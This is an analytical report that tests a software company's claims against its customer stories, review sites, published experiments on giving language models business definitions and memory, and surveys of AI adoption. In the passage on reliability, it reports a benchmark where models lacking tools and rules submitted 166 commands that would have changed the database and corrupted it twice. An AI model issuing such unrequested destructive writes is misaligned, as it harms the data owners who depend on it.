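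Automating 60% of the work cannot by itself make a project ten times faster. If software instantly does 60 hours of a 100-hour job and the other 40 hours take as long as before, the job is 2.5 times faster. Automating 70% makes it 3.3 times faster, and a tenfold gain requires automating 90%. Smaller teams also spend less time coordinating, which could speed up the work further, but hardly enough to make it ten times faster.

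On the company's home page, the 60% is the share of an application that comes from the skills library, so it may not refer to hours. Ready-made modules could make up 60% of the code but much less of the labour, because a login screen takes less time to build than a client's pricing exceptions.

The likely baseline for the tenfold claim is nine months, which RapidCanvas's old slide deck *Augmented Intelligence* gave as the typical time to launch a machine-learning system. The deck credited the figure to the research firm Gartner and the share prospectus of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses and so has an incentive to describe ordinary projects as slow. A tenth of nine months is about four weeks, but most of the projects in RapidCanvas's own customer stories took longer. One took five months, another three months and a third just under six weeks, or roughly two, three and six and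 a half times faster than the nine-month norm.

More recently, RapidCanvas has claimed on its home page that the time from start to launch is "70% faster" than a year earlier, but it does not give the number of weeks. If projects took ten weeks a year earlier, they could now take three (70% less time) or nearly six (70% more speed).

Each claim would need its own comparison:

- For the 70% of coding tasks, RapidCanvas would need a fixed list of tasks, the hours engineers normally spend on each, and the hours they spend correcting the agent's work.
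- For the 60% of building work, it would need time records from similar projects with and without the toolkit.
- For the tenfold speed and 80% saving, it would need rival bids or finished projects for the same specification, with several years of running costs included.

Running costs matter because clients pay RapidCanvas every year. In a hypothetical case, a conventional supplier charges $500,000 to build an application and $50,000 a year to maintain it from the second year, while a subscription costs $100,000 a year. The subscription is 80% cheaper in the first year. Over five years, the conventional application costs $700,000 and the subscription $500,000, which reduces the saving to 29%. The subscription may cover several applications, which would increase the saving.

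### The customer stories

RapidCanvas has published results for about ten customers. The table lists the main ones and the stage of the company's development each appears to belong to.

| Customer | Task | Reported result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzlon, wind turbines | Predicting breakdowns | 83% of gearbox failures predicted 45 days ahead; $35 million saved | Earlier no-code tool |
| MTE-Thomson, car parts | Demand forecasts and stock | 35% better operational efficiency; 50% less time on manual adjustments | Earlier no-code tool |
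| SFR3, property fund | Accounting | 16% fewer inconsistencies in vendor payments; 50% lower operating costs | Probably the earlier tool |
| Unnamed Fortune 200 payments company | Fraud investigations | 96% less time per investigation; $800,000 lower costs | AI agents with human experts |
| Treetech, electrical monitoring | Predicting equipment faults | 30% improvement in its clients' operating expenses | Unclear |
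| DPCR, Djibouti roads | Finding road defects | No figures | Unclear |
| Citwell, supply-chain consultancy | Building systems for its own clients | As little as three weeks instead of 30 or more | Unclear |
| Atolls, shopping platform | Matching invoices and revenue | 90% less processing time; $72,000 a year saved | Probably recent |
| Unnamed equipment distributor | Demand forecasts and stock | Not yet measured | Present service |

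The largest savings come from the older cases. In the Suzlon story, RapidCanvas still describes its product as a no-code tool for business leaders. Sumability's *RapidCanvas Raises $7.5M to Empower Non-Technical Users to Build AI Solutions* shows that MTE-Thomson's two percentages were already public at the time of the seed round in March 2024. CaseStudies, a directory of suppliers' success stories, lists Suzlon, MTE-Thomson and SFR3 under RapidCanvas's old promise of AI without professional services.

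These cases have some relevance to the current service. Despite the no-code label, RapidCanvas's own team did the work at MTE-Thomson, from cleaning the data to building the dashboard. The cases are evidence that the company's engineers can deliver a useful forecasting system, but not that the Enterprise Context Engine or AI agents that write code are effective.

#### MTE-Thomson

The account of the Brazilian manufacturer is the most detailed. According to RapidCanvas's *Leveraging AI for Demand Forecasting and Inventory Optimization*, the manufacturer makes more than 3,000 products. In three months, RapidCanvas built a model that forecasts demand from past sales and a second system that turns the forecasts into stock levels, allowing for delivery times and a safety margin.

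The forecasts improved less than readers might infer from the headline figures. The mean absolute percentage error, the average percentage by which forecasts miss actual sales, improved by 9%. An error of 40%, for example, would have fallen to 36.4% if RapidCanvas means 9% of the error, or to 31% if it means nine percentage points. Average stock fell without more shortages in 67% of cases. In the rest, it either did not fall or fell while shortages increased.

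RapidCanvas says that less manual work saved the customer over $200,000 and that better ordering could "potentially" recover another $200,000 a year in lost sales. It says leaner stock freed nearly $500,000, which is mostly a one-time gain in cash that the customer no longer ties up in parts. RapidCanvas's later sales page, *Make every planning decision count*, describes this last sum as $500,000 "saved" and reports a 27-fold return on the investment.

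The company does not show how it calculated that return. Even if all three sums count, for a total of about $900,000, a 27-fold return implies that MTE-Thomson paid only about $33,000. That would be a low price for a three-month project, which suggests that RapidCanvas either charged early customers little or left some costs out of the calculation.

#### SFR3

RapidCanvas's home page lists a "50% reduction in operation costs" for SFR3. In its longer account, the company says costs were half those of a custom system built by full-time employees. SFR3 apparently never built that system, so the 50% is relative to an estimated cost. It also fits poorly with the general claim of 80% lower cost.

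According to the same account, faster processing saves over $1 million a year, with further savings from not needing more than ten full-time employees. SFR3 had run the process through RapidCanvas for one quarter, so the annual figure is probably a projection from that quarter, unless RapidCanvas updated it later.

#### The fraud case and the newer stories

RapidCanvas's *AI and Process Automation Cut eCommerce Transaction Fraud Analysis Time by 96%* is about a payments company that it does not name. A 96% reduction would cut an hour's investigation to less than two and a half minutes. For fraud work, it matters more whether the faster process still catches the same fraud and clears the same honest customers. Neither headline figure measures this, and outsiders cannot ask the customer because it is anonymous.

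The Atolls result is smaller and easier to believe, because a saving of $72,000 a year is about what one might expect from removing most of one or two people's routine work. RapidCanvas also reports that Turim, another finance client, had a basic working version within two weeks and now processes each reconciliation file in under two minutes. At the client with the 7,000 supplier emails, the software processes roughly 60% of invoices without human help, but RapidCanvas does not give an error rate for those invoices.

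The customer story closest to RapidCanvas's current service has no results yet. *How a distributor turned guesswork into pipeline aware forecasting* describes a five-month project that began with the two-day workshop. The system forecasts sales of construction machines from ten years of deliveries, then adjusts each forecast for deals the sales team is negotiating, discounted according to how often similar deals have closed. The approach is sensible, and RapidCanvas openly says it is still "in the measurement window".

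The distributor's managers had estimated that a 10% improvement in forecast accuracy could save $3 million to $5 million a year, and RapidCanvas presents this estimate as part of the problem it came to solve. On the later sales page, RapidCanvas says the distributor "identified" $3–5 million in potential savings within five months of connecting its data, which makes the managers' earlier estimate read like a finding of the project.

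### Confirmation from customers

Several named executives endorse RapidCanvas in quotations, almost all of them on the company's own website. Arthur Strommer, vice president of MTE-Thomson, gives the 35% and 50% figures. Daniel Pedrosa, Treetech's chief executive, gives the 30% figure, and Laurent Penard, Citwell's founder, gives the three-week figure. None of these quotations includes a sum of money.

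Two of the three also have something to sell. Treetech supplies monitoring systems to utilities, so the 30% figure is a supplier's account of its clients' gains. Citwell offers RapidCanvas's technology to its own clients. Penard's "as little as three weeks" is a best case compared with a general estimate for traditional projects.

MTE-Thomson is the best-supported case because its chief executive also appears in a video in RapidCanvas's *Our customers are using AI to transform their businesses*. RapidCanvas says he cut planning time from a week to hours and reduced lost sales by 20%.

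A reviewer on the software review site G2 describes DPCR's system for finding road defects in dashcam, drone and satellite images, and complains that it slows down on long videos. The review is decent evidence from outside the company's website that the system exists and that people use it, but it does not show how many defects the software finds or misses.

Suzlon is the weakest in this respect, although it has by far the largest saving. Suunil Narula, its chief of administration, called the platform "incredibly user-friendly" in RapidCanvas's *AI-Driven Efficiency for Energy & Utilities*, but the endorsement includes no figures for failures or savings. Suzlon no longer appears in the customer list or quotations in RapidCanvas's *AI Success Stories*, although its endorsement came first in an earlier version of the page. The contract may have ended, or RapidCanvas may have wanted newer names.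 The case study is still online.

### Working through the Suzlon figures

RapidCanvas's models use sensor data from Suzlon's turbines and historical records to warn of parts that are likely to fail. Predicting 83% of gearbox failures 45 days ahead would give a maintenance crew time to order parts and schedule the repair for a calm day. But the percentage covers only turbines that failed, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and too many of those would make the predictions useless.

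The missing number is the false-alarm rate. The following example uses invented numbers, apart from the 83%. An operator has 1,000 turbines, and 30 gearboxes fail in a year. The model catches 25 of them and misses five. Of the 970 healthy turbines, it wrongly flags some as well:

- If it flags 5% of the healthy turbines, there are about 49 false alarms. Only 25 of 74 warnings are real, or one in three.
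- If it flags 1%, there are about 10 false alarms, and 25 of 35 warnings are real, or roughly seven in ten.

In the first case, crews climb two healthy turbines for every faulty one, which may still be worthwhile if an inspection is cheap and a broken gearbox is very expensive. In the second case, the model is clearly good. RapidCanvas's case study is consistent with both cases, and with much worse rates. The period the rate covers also matters, because a 1% false-alarm rate every month would produce about 116 false alarms a year.

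The savings are just as hard to determine. An older page gives $50,000 per turbine, which matches $35 million if the system covered 700 turbines. RapidCanvas does not give the fleet's size or the number of years the savings cover. At the same assumed failure rate of 3%, 700 turbines would have 21 gearbox failures a year, and the model would catch about 17. Each early warning would then have to save around $2 million to reach $35 million in one year, or about $400,000 to reach it over five years. Some of the money may also have come from other parts of the turbine or from higher output, both of which RapidCanvas mentions.

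It would also help to know how many of these failures Suzlon's engineers would have noticed without the model. If they would have caught 15 of the 25 from noise, oil samples or ordinary alarms, the model's contribution would be the other ten.

### What a control group would add

RapidCanvas's success stories show that it can complete projects in several industries and that some customers were pleased enough to appear in its marketing. They don't show how the typical customer fares, because companies choose good results to publicize. If ten of 75 customers had good results, the other 65 could have done just as well or been disappointed.

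Even an accurate before-and-after figure can mislead, because other things change over the same period. Suppose a manufacturer installs a forecasting system in January and holds 12% less stock by December. Suppliers may have become more reliable that year, so everyone needed less stock. Companies also tend to seek help after an unusually bad year, and the next year is often better whatever they do.

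A control group would separate these effects, but none of the published stories mentions one. The manufacturer could assign half of its products at random to the new system and keep planning the rest with spreadsheets. If stock fell by 12% for the products on the new system and by 8% for the rest, the system's contribution would be about four percentage points. A company with 3,000 products, such as MTE-Thomson, could run this test in a few months at little cost.

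### Review sites

RapidCanvas presents its G2 award as a reflection of "real business outcomes", but reviews measure how satisfied people are rather than business results.

Some of the high scores are old or come from very few reviewers. Capterra's *RapidCanvas Software Review 2026* (2026) gives an average of 4.8 out of 5 from five reviews, four of them from December 2022, more than a year before the company announced AutoAI. RapidCanvas also displays scores of 4.8 from GetApp and Software Advice, but these are sister sites of Capterra, so the scores probably come from the same five reviews. On TrustRadius, the score is 8.2 out of 10 from three reviewers. Two used the software for proofs of concept, an early stage that RapidCanvas now says is the easy part, and the third calls himself a "solution provider" of RapidCanvas.

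G2 has the most reviews. Its *RapidCanvas Reviews* page shows an average of 4.8 stars from 38 people; 33 gave five stars and only one gave fewer than four. An earlier version of the page showed 35 reviews, with none in the previous two months. Three more arrived in April 2026. G2 invited those three reviewers on the seller's behalf and labels their reviews as incentivised. This practice is common on review sites and does not make the reviews false, but satisfied customers are more likely to be invited and to accept.

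The written comments are more informative than the star ratings. In G2's *RapidCanvas Reviews & Product Details*, one April reviewer says the team has not yet had the chance to test the product fully. Another user says set-up took three to four months and reports trouble extracting data and getting precise feedback from the AI. One reviewer is a psychologist who used the software for eye-tracking research, which has little to do with the large businesses RapidCanvas now targets. On average, G2's reviewers report taking two months to implement the product and five months to earn back its cost. If accurate, those times are good for business software, but they are closer to the three-month project at MTE-Thomson than to a tenfold gain in speed.

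Brian Heckler of Virtas Partners, whose praise for the staff appears on RapidCanvas's home page, also wrote on G2 that the initial set-up was slow to gain momentum. He put this down partly to the state of the company and its technology 18 months earlier. Another April reviewer, a sales executive, was impressed by how quickly the engineers understood an unfamiliar business but thought they should have stayed on site for longer than about three-quarters of a day. They had to fill in the gaps through weekly meetings. RapidCanvas says its competitors neglect this step of learning how the client works.

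## Controlled tests of the techniques the service relies on

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of RapidCanvas's platform. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a global bank's innovation laboratory comparing ten agent platforms, but RapidCanvas was not among them. In an article about the Enterprise Context Engine, RapidCanvas says that agents working from raw data typically reach 10–20% accuracy on complex business tasks, and that adding business context brings this "closer to 90%". It doesn't name the tasks, the source or the method.

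The experiments below test other groups' use of the same techniques, so they are evidence about whether the approach can work, but not about how well RapidCanvas carries it out.

### Giving a model the company's definitions

Most of these experiments use questions about databases, because the answers are easy to check. A model gets a question in plain English, such as "What is the average time to settle a claim?", and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The tester then runs the query and compares its result with the result of an expert's query.

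*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), an early experiment, tested GPT-4 on 43 insurance questions. The model got 16.7% right when it had only a description of the database tables, and 54.2% when it queried a knowledge graph, which maps business concepts and the links between them. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right without the graph and more than a third right with it. All three researchers worked for data.world, whose platform hosted the test.

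Models have improved a lot since then. dbt Labs, which sells software for storing business definitions, ran 11 of those questions in 2023 and again in early 2026, 20 times each. Its product generates the SQL, so the model only has to choose the right measure and categories. In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) report scores for the product that were 27.8 percentage points higher than those for model-written SQL in 2023, but only 8.2 points higher in 2026.

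That average understates the benefit on questions the product could handle. In 2026 the product answered eight of the 11 questions perfectly and could not handle the other three. On the eight it answered, it led by 38 or 49 points, depending on the model, compared with 56 points in 2023. dbt Labs then added three better-organised tables to the database. The product could then answer all 11 questions, and the accuracy of model-written SQL rose from 64.5% to between 84% and 90%, so tidier data accounted for much of the remaining difference.

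These 11 questions are now too easy to distinguish between good systems. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports that another supplier's software gave 220 correct answers out of 220 without hand-written definitions.

In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retailer's data. The models got 46–51% right with only the database structure, and 68–69% right with a document of about 9,000 characters that defined the retailer's terms and measures. Without the document, for example, models often added together the inventory table's daily counts for each product, which gave stock levels about 1,000 times too high. Both researchers work for Cube, which also sells this kind of software.

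*Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) reports the most useful experiment for judging RapidCanvas's design, because it separates the definitions from the software that delivers them. The 401 tasks concern a payments company's data, and the hard ones mostly depend on its fee rules. For instance, a blank field in a fee rule means the rule applies to everyone, not that the value is unknown. The table shows the share of hard tasks each model got right under four conditions.

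| What the model received | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Lookup tools with the definitions removed | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| The company's whole manual, pasted into the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tools with the definitions | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

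Adding the definitions to the empty tools raised scores by 26 to 36 points. Models also did much better when they could look up one rule at a time than when they were given the whole manual at once. Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from the pasted manual. *EntSQL* (2026) reports a similar pattern on harder questions, where the best score was 6.8% without documents, 15.9% with long documents and 21.4% with short passages chosen by experts. These results support RapidCanvas's decision to have its engine select the context for each task instead of giving an agent everything.

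The tests don't show that the benefit disappears as models improve. In Ye's test, the full set of tools and definitions added 41, 34, 46 and 40 points, from the weakest model to the strongest. A better model writes better SQL, but it must still be given any conventions that exist only inside one company. However, GPT-5.6 is no longer the newest model, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

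The definitions also helped only with the subject they covered, which was fees. Of the 332 hard tasks, 294 were about fees. On the other 38, GPT-5.6 got 11 right with the definitions and 14 with the database structure alone. This adds to the doubt about RapidCanvas's claim that a client's second application costs less, at least when that application concerns a different part of the business.

The rise from 10–20% to 90% that RapidCanvas describes is at the high end of these results but not impossible. Ye cites a report from the database company MotherDuck, whose stored guidance added 72 points on the same payments benchmark and brought one model to 418 correct answers out of 419. But the benchmark's 450 questions are variations on only 113 patterns, so a supplier can prepare for most of them, while a client's employees will ask questions nobody prepared for. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent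 for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports 94% on a different set of 547 tasks and notes the same danger of fitting the definitions to the test.

The evidence strongly supports writing down a company's rules, but it lends less support to paying RapidCanvas to do it, since a good analyst could write a 9,000-character document in a few days.

### Context that changes with use

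The definitions in those tests stayed fixed, while the Enterprise Context Engine keeps adding to its store. RapidCanvas says the system "improves continuously" as employees correct it, and that corrections to one agent can help the others. Experiments with agents that write their own notes suggest that performance can decline after improving in this way.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 33 abstract puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model was given correct solutions, summarised lessons from them, and then used those lessons on the same puzzles. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. Each rewrite of the notes lost useful details or turned a narrow lesson into a general rule.

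Newer models that managed their own notes did better at first. Over 400 steps, GPT-5.5 went from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, still above where it started. Puzzles differ greatly from purchase orders, and a company's rules should be easier to state correctly than a puzzle's hidden pattern. But repeated rewriting caused the decline, and it could affect any store that a model maintains.

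Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, studied how stored lessons cause mistakes. They collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without stored lessons. A second model compared the failed and successful runs and traced 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. In 70 cases the lesson was wrong. In others it was correct but meant for a different situation, or the agent misused it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad, vaguely worded lessons did more damage to neighbouring tasks than specific ones.

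The most business-like tasks in Lee and colleagues' study involved customer service for a simulated shop. The agent scored 86.8% with no stored lessons and between 82.5% and 86.4% with three older methods of storing them. These differences are about the size of the variation between trials, so the older methods probably didn't help. The researchers' own method links each lesson to the full record of the task it came from, and the agent can check that record before acting. With this method, the agent scored 88.2% on the shop tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, it averaged 90.2%, compared with 79.5% with no lessons.

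RapidCanvas's version history, source records and staff reviews are the right kind of protection. None of the stores in these experiments had a person approving each entry, so the results are mainly a reason for caution about entries that RapidCanvas admits through automatic checks alone.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) tested one such check, a rule that admitted a new entry only if it agreed with most of the entries already stored. Once most stored entries were false, the rule admitted more false ones and rejected corrections. A client could run into a milder form of this problem if five old documents gave last year's discount limit and one gave the new limit. The paper also cites a finding that the best models detect stored facts that are no longer valid only about 55% of the time. That is weak support for RapidCanvas's claim that its engine "knows when it doesn't know".

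*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) examined 805 snapshots of agents' memory stores and found that growing similarity between entries did not give advance warning of a decline.

### Getting the same task right every time

A model that answers correctly once may fail on the next attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. The best result was 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

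These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary office work. The exam uses questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. The results are therefore more worrying for an application that reads scanned invoices than for one that reads database records. On the other hand, each question took only one exchange, while a business application usually takes many steps.

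Small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an application needs 20 steps to process an invoice and gets each step right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, it processes about 67% of invoices (0.98²⁰) without a mistake. Reaching 90% would require about 99.5% accuracy at each step. Checks that caught and fixed half of the mistakes would raise the 67% to about 82%.

The 67% figure is somewhat pessimistic because real failures tend to cluster. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images and land records, put 226 questions to each model three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 89% of the time on average. If its failures had been independent, it would have been right all three times on about 70% of the questions, but the actual figure was 85%. Most of its wrong answers came from 20 questions that it got wrong every time. Invoices are likely to behave similarly, with a few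 awkward suppliers accounting for most of the errors.

The drawback of clustering is that comparing two runs of an application will expose an occasional slip but not a mistake the application makes every time. The choice of model also matters here, since Opus 5.5 gave both right and wrong answers on 13 questions, while GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent model, did so on 100.

Moving work from the model into ordinary software removes some of this variation. *GROUND* (2026) found that properties enforced by software were the same in every run with every model, while those that depended on a model's judgement, such as noticing that a term had no definition, still varied. In Ye's test, models without the lookup tools and their stated rules submitted 166 commands that would have changed the database, and corrupted it twice. Models with the tools and rules submitted no such commands. RapidCanvas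 can write to a client's main business systems, so such fixed limits matter more to its clients than a few more points of accuracy.

### How far automatic checks can be trusted

RapidCanvas has not published how often the Operational Harness's automatic scores, such as those for summaries, match a human reader's judgement. The experiments on database questions offer some guidance, although summaries, unlike queries, don't usually have a right answer.

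Automatic grading works best with an answer key. Rumiantsau and Fokeev used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and gave it the correct query and its results. The judge came from the same family as two of the models it graded, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Even a good key can introduce bias. Ye reconstructed the payments benchmark's secret answers, and grading with them agreed with the official grading on 382 of 401 tasks. In all 19 disagreements, grading with the reconstructed key had marked a wrong answer correct. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 51.9% on hard tasks with the definitions and 18.8% with the pasted manual under official grading, so the difference was real, but the scores in the table are a few points too high.

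Before launch, RapidCanvas can test an application on cases that people have already settled, but in daily operation it has no known answers to check against. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test in which leading models were right about 75% of the time when checking SQL queries for errors of meaning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are wrong and a checker is right 75% of the time about both good and bad queries. It catches 75 of the bad ones, misses 25 and wrongly flags 225 good ones. Simpler checks do worse on this kind of error, because a wrong query often runs normally and returns a plausible number, as *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out.

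Human judges are also an imperfect standard. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research by Messer and colleagues in which 28 people graded computing students' work using the same marking guide. Their agreement was close to zero, and they were inconsistent even when regrading work they had already graded. If RapidCanvas published an agreement rate for summaries, it would also need to report how often two human reviewers agreed with each other.

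### What a direct test would look like

At the bank, a panel watched suppliers present their platforms and scored each one on nine criteria, including memory, planning and ease of use. Eight of the nine scores closely tracked the total, even though there is no obvious reason why a platform with good memory would also support open technical standards. Ali and colleagues concluded that the panel had been scoring the presentation as much as the product. They recommend that buyers set the tasks, run the software on their own systems, repeat each task and reject any platform that fails a basic control, whatever its other scores.

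One RapidCanvas client could do this with a single application. Matching invoices is a good candidate because clerks have already settled thousands of them. RapidCanvas would freeze the client's stored context on a given date, and the client would then pick 300 later invoices. The same underlying model would process them under four conditions, borrowed from Ye's experiment:

- the database structure alone
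- the database structure and the client's finance manual
- the Enterprise Context Engine with its definitions removed
- the complete Enterprise Context Engine

Each invoice would be processed five times under each condition, and only those handled correctly all five times would count as successes. Two clerks would grade the results without knowing which condition had produced them. With 300 invoices, a difference of ten percentage points would be hard to attribute to chance. The client would also divide the full cost, including the engineers' hours, by the number of successes.

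The client could test the claim about gaps by planting 50 outdated or contradictory rules in the source documents and counting how many the engine flags. To see whether the store improves with use, the client could compare the frozen copy with the live one after six months. It could test the Operational Harness by mixing deliberately faulty summaries with good ones and comparing the software's verdicts with those of two reviewers.

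An investor would be most interested in the difference in performance between the finance manual and the complete engine. If the manual did nearly as well, clients would be paying mainly for engineers who write down how the business works, and RapidCanvas's margins would depend on how cheaply it could employ them.

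## Surveys and statistics on moving AI from trial to daily use

Even if the techniques work, RapidCanvas needs enough companies that want its help. It claims that businesses in its target range, $100 million to $10 billion in annual revenue, have AI budgets but few AI systems in production. Deutscher gave a lower ceiling of $1 billion, which would matter because a company with $5 billion in revenue can usually afford its own AI team.

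### RapidCanvas's 400 conversations

RapidCanvas bases its claim on conversations with more than 400 business leaders, which Salivio called the company's "own market research". According to Bacudo, most top executives expected a return on AI spending within six to 12 months, but few had moved beyond proofs of concept. Salivio wrote "many" executives instead of "most", and neither gave a percentage.

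RapidCanvas has not explained how it chose these leaders, when it spoke to them or what it asked. Some of the conversations may have been sales calls. In June, Wells (2026) reported much the same pattern in *The Principles of AI Success*, an article on RapidCanvas's website, citing conversations with prospective clients. Most had pilots running, but relatively few had taken them into production.

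Prospective clients are a poor sample for estimating how many companies have moved AI into daily use, because a company whose AI already works has less reason to talk to a supplier. Suppose that 1,000 companies have AI in production and 1,000 do not. If 5% of the first group and 35% of the second agree to talk, RapidCanvas would speak to 400 companies, and seven out of eight would have no AI in production, although the true share is half.

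At least some clients do have this problem. Wells describes how the payments company Corpay put a broad AI sales analyst on hold for more than nine months because nobody could define success. Corpay and RapidCanvas then built a much narrower tool that prepares one team for negotiations. They wanted 75% of the team to use it within 90 days and reached that target two days after launch. The target measured only use, and Wells gives no figure for savings.

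### Official statistics by company size

Statistical offices choose their samples more carefully, but they group companies by number of employees instead of revenue. At $300,000 of revenue per employee, a company with $100 million in revenue has about 330 employees, so most of RapidCanvas's target market probably falls into the group with 250 or more employees.

In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms in that group reported using AI, compared with 32% of firms with 100 to 249 employees and 19.8% of all firms. The data come from a nationally representative survey run every two weeks and cover 14 December 2025 to 3 May 2026. The survey asks whether a business used AI in any function in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about use in producing goods or services, so older figures are not comparable. Poleg's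 *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to 9 August 2026 and still finds use at only a little over a third of the largest firms.

Adoption also varies by industry. About 34% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 14% of retailers, and RapidCanvas sells to both.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 57% of firms using AI between November 2025 and January 2026 had it in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%) and strategy and business development (45%). Most of RapidCanvas's published projects concern accounting, stock and maintenance, so its potential clients may well already use AI, but not in those areas.

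Firms' stated plans suggest that AI use will grow steadily rather than rapidly. Between December and May, 20–23% of all American firms expected to be using AI within six months. Such forecasts have been fairly reliable. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share were using it, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

European figures show the same gap between large and small firms. Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 20% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% in 2023, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) gives Eurostat's 2024 figures by size as 41% of large firms, 21% of medium-sized firms and 11% of small ones. In Ireland, the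 national statistics office (CSO) found that 57.7% of large firms and 28.6% of medium-sized ones used AI in 2025. The Irish figures count several older techniques, including data mining, which was the most common use.

Eurostat also asked companies why they did not use AI, and lack of technical expertise stood out among both medium-sized and large firms, according to Euronews (2026). This is the best independent support for RapidCanvas's argument that its target customers lack the necessary staff, although it applies to companies that have not started using AI.

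### Surveys of mid-sized companies

Surveys by consultants and banks cover companies closer to RapidCanvas's revenue range. The most useful is by RSM (2026), an audit, tax and consulting firm, which questioned 1,030 managers in the United States and Canada between 5 and 16 March 2026. The 827 American respondents mostly worked for companies with revenue between $30 million and $10 billion. All had some influence over technology spending, and their companies already used AI, if only in a pilot.

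RSM found that 58% of respondents planned to spend at least $1 million on AI in the current financial year, and 84% expected to spend more the year after. Of those expecting an increase, 40% said they would probably cut external consulting, so some of the extra money may come from there. That could help RapidCanvas, which presents itself as an alternative to consultants, unless clients count its engineers as consultants too.

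Although 86% of respondents said they had partly or fully integrated AI into their operations, only 36% had fully embedded it in core processes. Among those that had run pilots in the previous two years, 51% rated the pilots' success as moderate or limited, most often because of poor data (53%) or trouble connecting AI to existing systems (47%). Sonya King, a consulting director at RSM Canada, said few organisations were building advanced custom systems. RSM sells advice on these problems, so it has a reason to emphasise them. RSM's press release, *The Middle Market Has Embraced AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), is more upbeat and says mid-sized companies have "moved decisively" from experiments to execution.

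RSM's survey does not confirm the shortage of staff. About 88% of respondents agreed that they had the right in-house experts, although nearly half of those agreed only "somewhat", and 52% were already using outside consultants or advisers. Managers who influence technology spending may be reluctant to call their own company's team inadequate, so the use of outsiders is probably a better guide to whether companies lack expertise. Even so, RapidCanvas cannot assume that a typical customer has nobody who could build an AI application.

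RSM Canada's *The middle market is embracing AI to drive innovation and efficiency* covers RSM's previous survey, which received 966 responses in February and March 2025. In that survey, 25% of companies using generative AI had fully integrated it. The 36% in 2026 suggests progress, but the comparison is loose because that figure refers to AI of all kinds.

Citizens' *2026 AI Trends in Financial Management* (2026), the bank's third annual survey of finance chiefs at mid-sized American companies, found an average reported return of 35%, below the 41% they would call a success, according to Monitor Daily. These estimates are more informative than a software buyer's general satisfaction, but they still depend on how each company values saved time. The survey also found that 97% of private equity firms considered a successful AI strategy attractive in a potential acquisition, which supports RapidCanvas's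 plan to reach customers through such firms.

### Large executive surveys

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys executives worldwide each year. Its 2025 survey had 1,993 participants in 105 countries and ran from 25 June to 29 July. PPC Land reported that 88% of participants said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and about a third had begun scaling it across the organisation.

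The 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Almost nine in ten again reported regular AI use. Among organisations using AI, 44% were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. The 38% is consistent with the "third" from 2025, which counted everyone surveyed, because 88% used AI that year and 38% of 88% is about 33%. The 2026 figure is a little under 40% of everyone surveyed.

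AI agents are much less widespread. IDM reports that 12% of respondents were scaling them in IT, 11% in knowledge management and only 3% in manufacturing. Large companies are ahead, according to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026). If so, companies with revenue below $1 billion probably need RapidCanvas's service more than those with around $10 billion.

The consulting firm KPMG (2026) found that 62% of organisations were "building, testing, or deploying" agents in the third quarter, up from 53% the quarter before. This figure is of little use here because it counts first experiments and finished systems together. The share that had deployed several agents working together rose from 6% to 25%, which is better evidence that companies are moving past trials.

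### The MIT NANDA report

The best-known statistic on AI project failure is that 95% of projects fail, and RapidCanvas uses a version of it. Wells wrote that about 95% of enterprise AI pilots never reach production and credited the figure to MIT NANDA, a project on networks of AI agents that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

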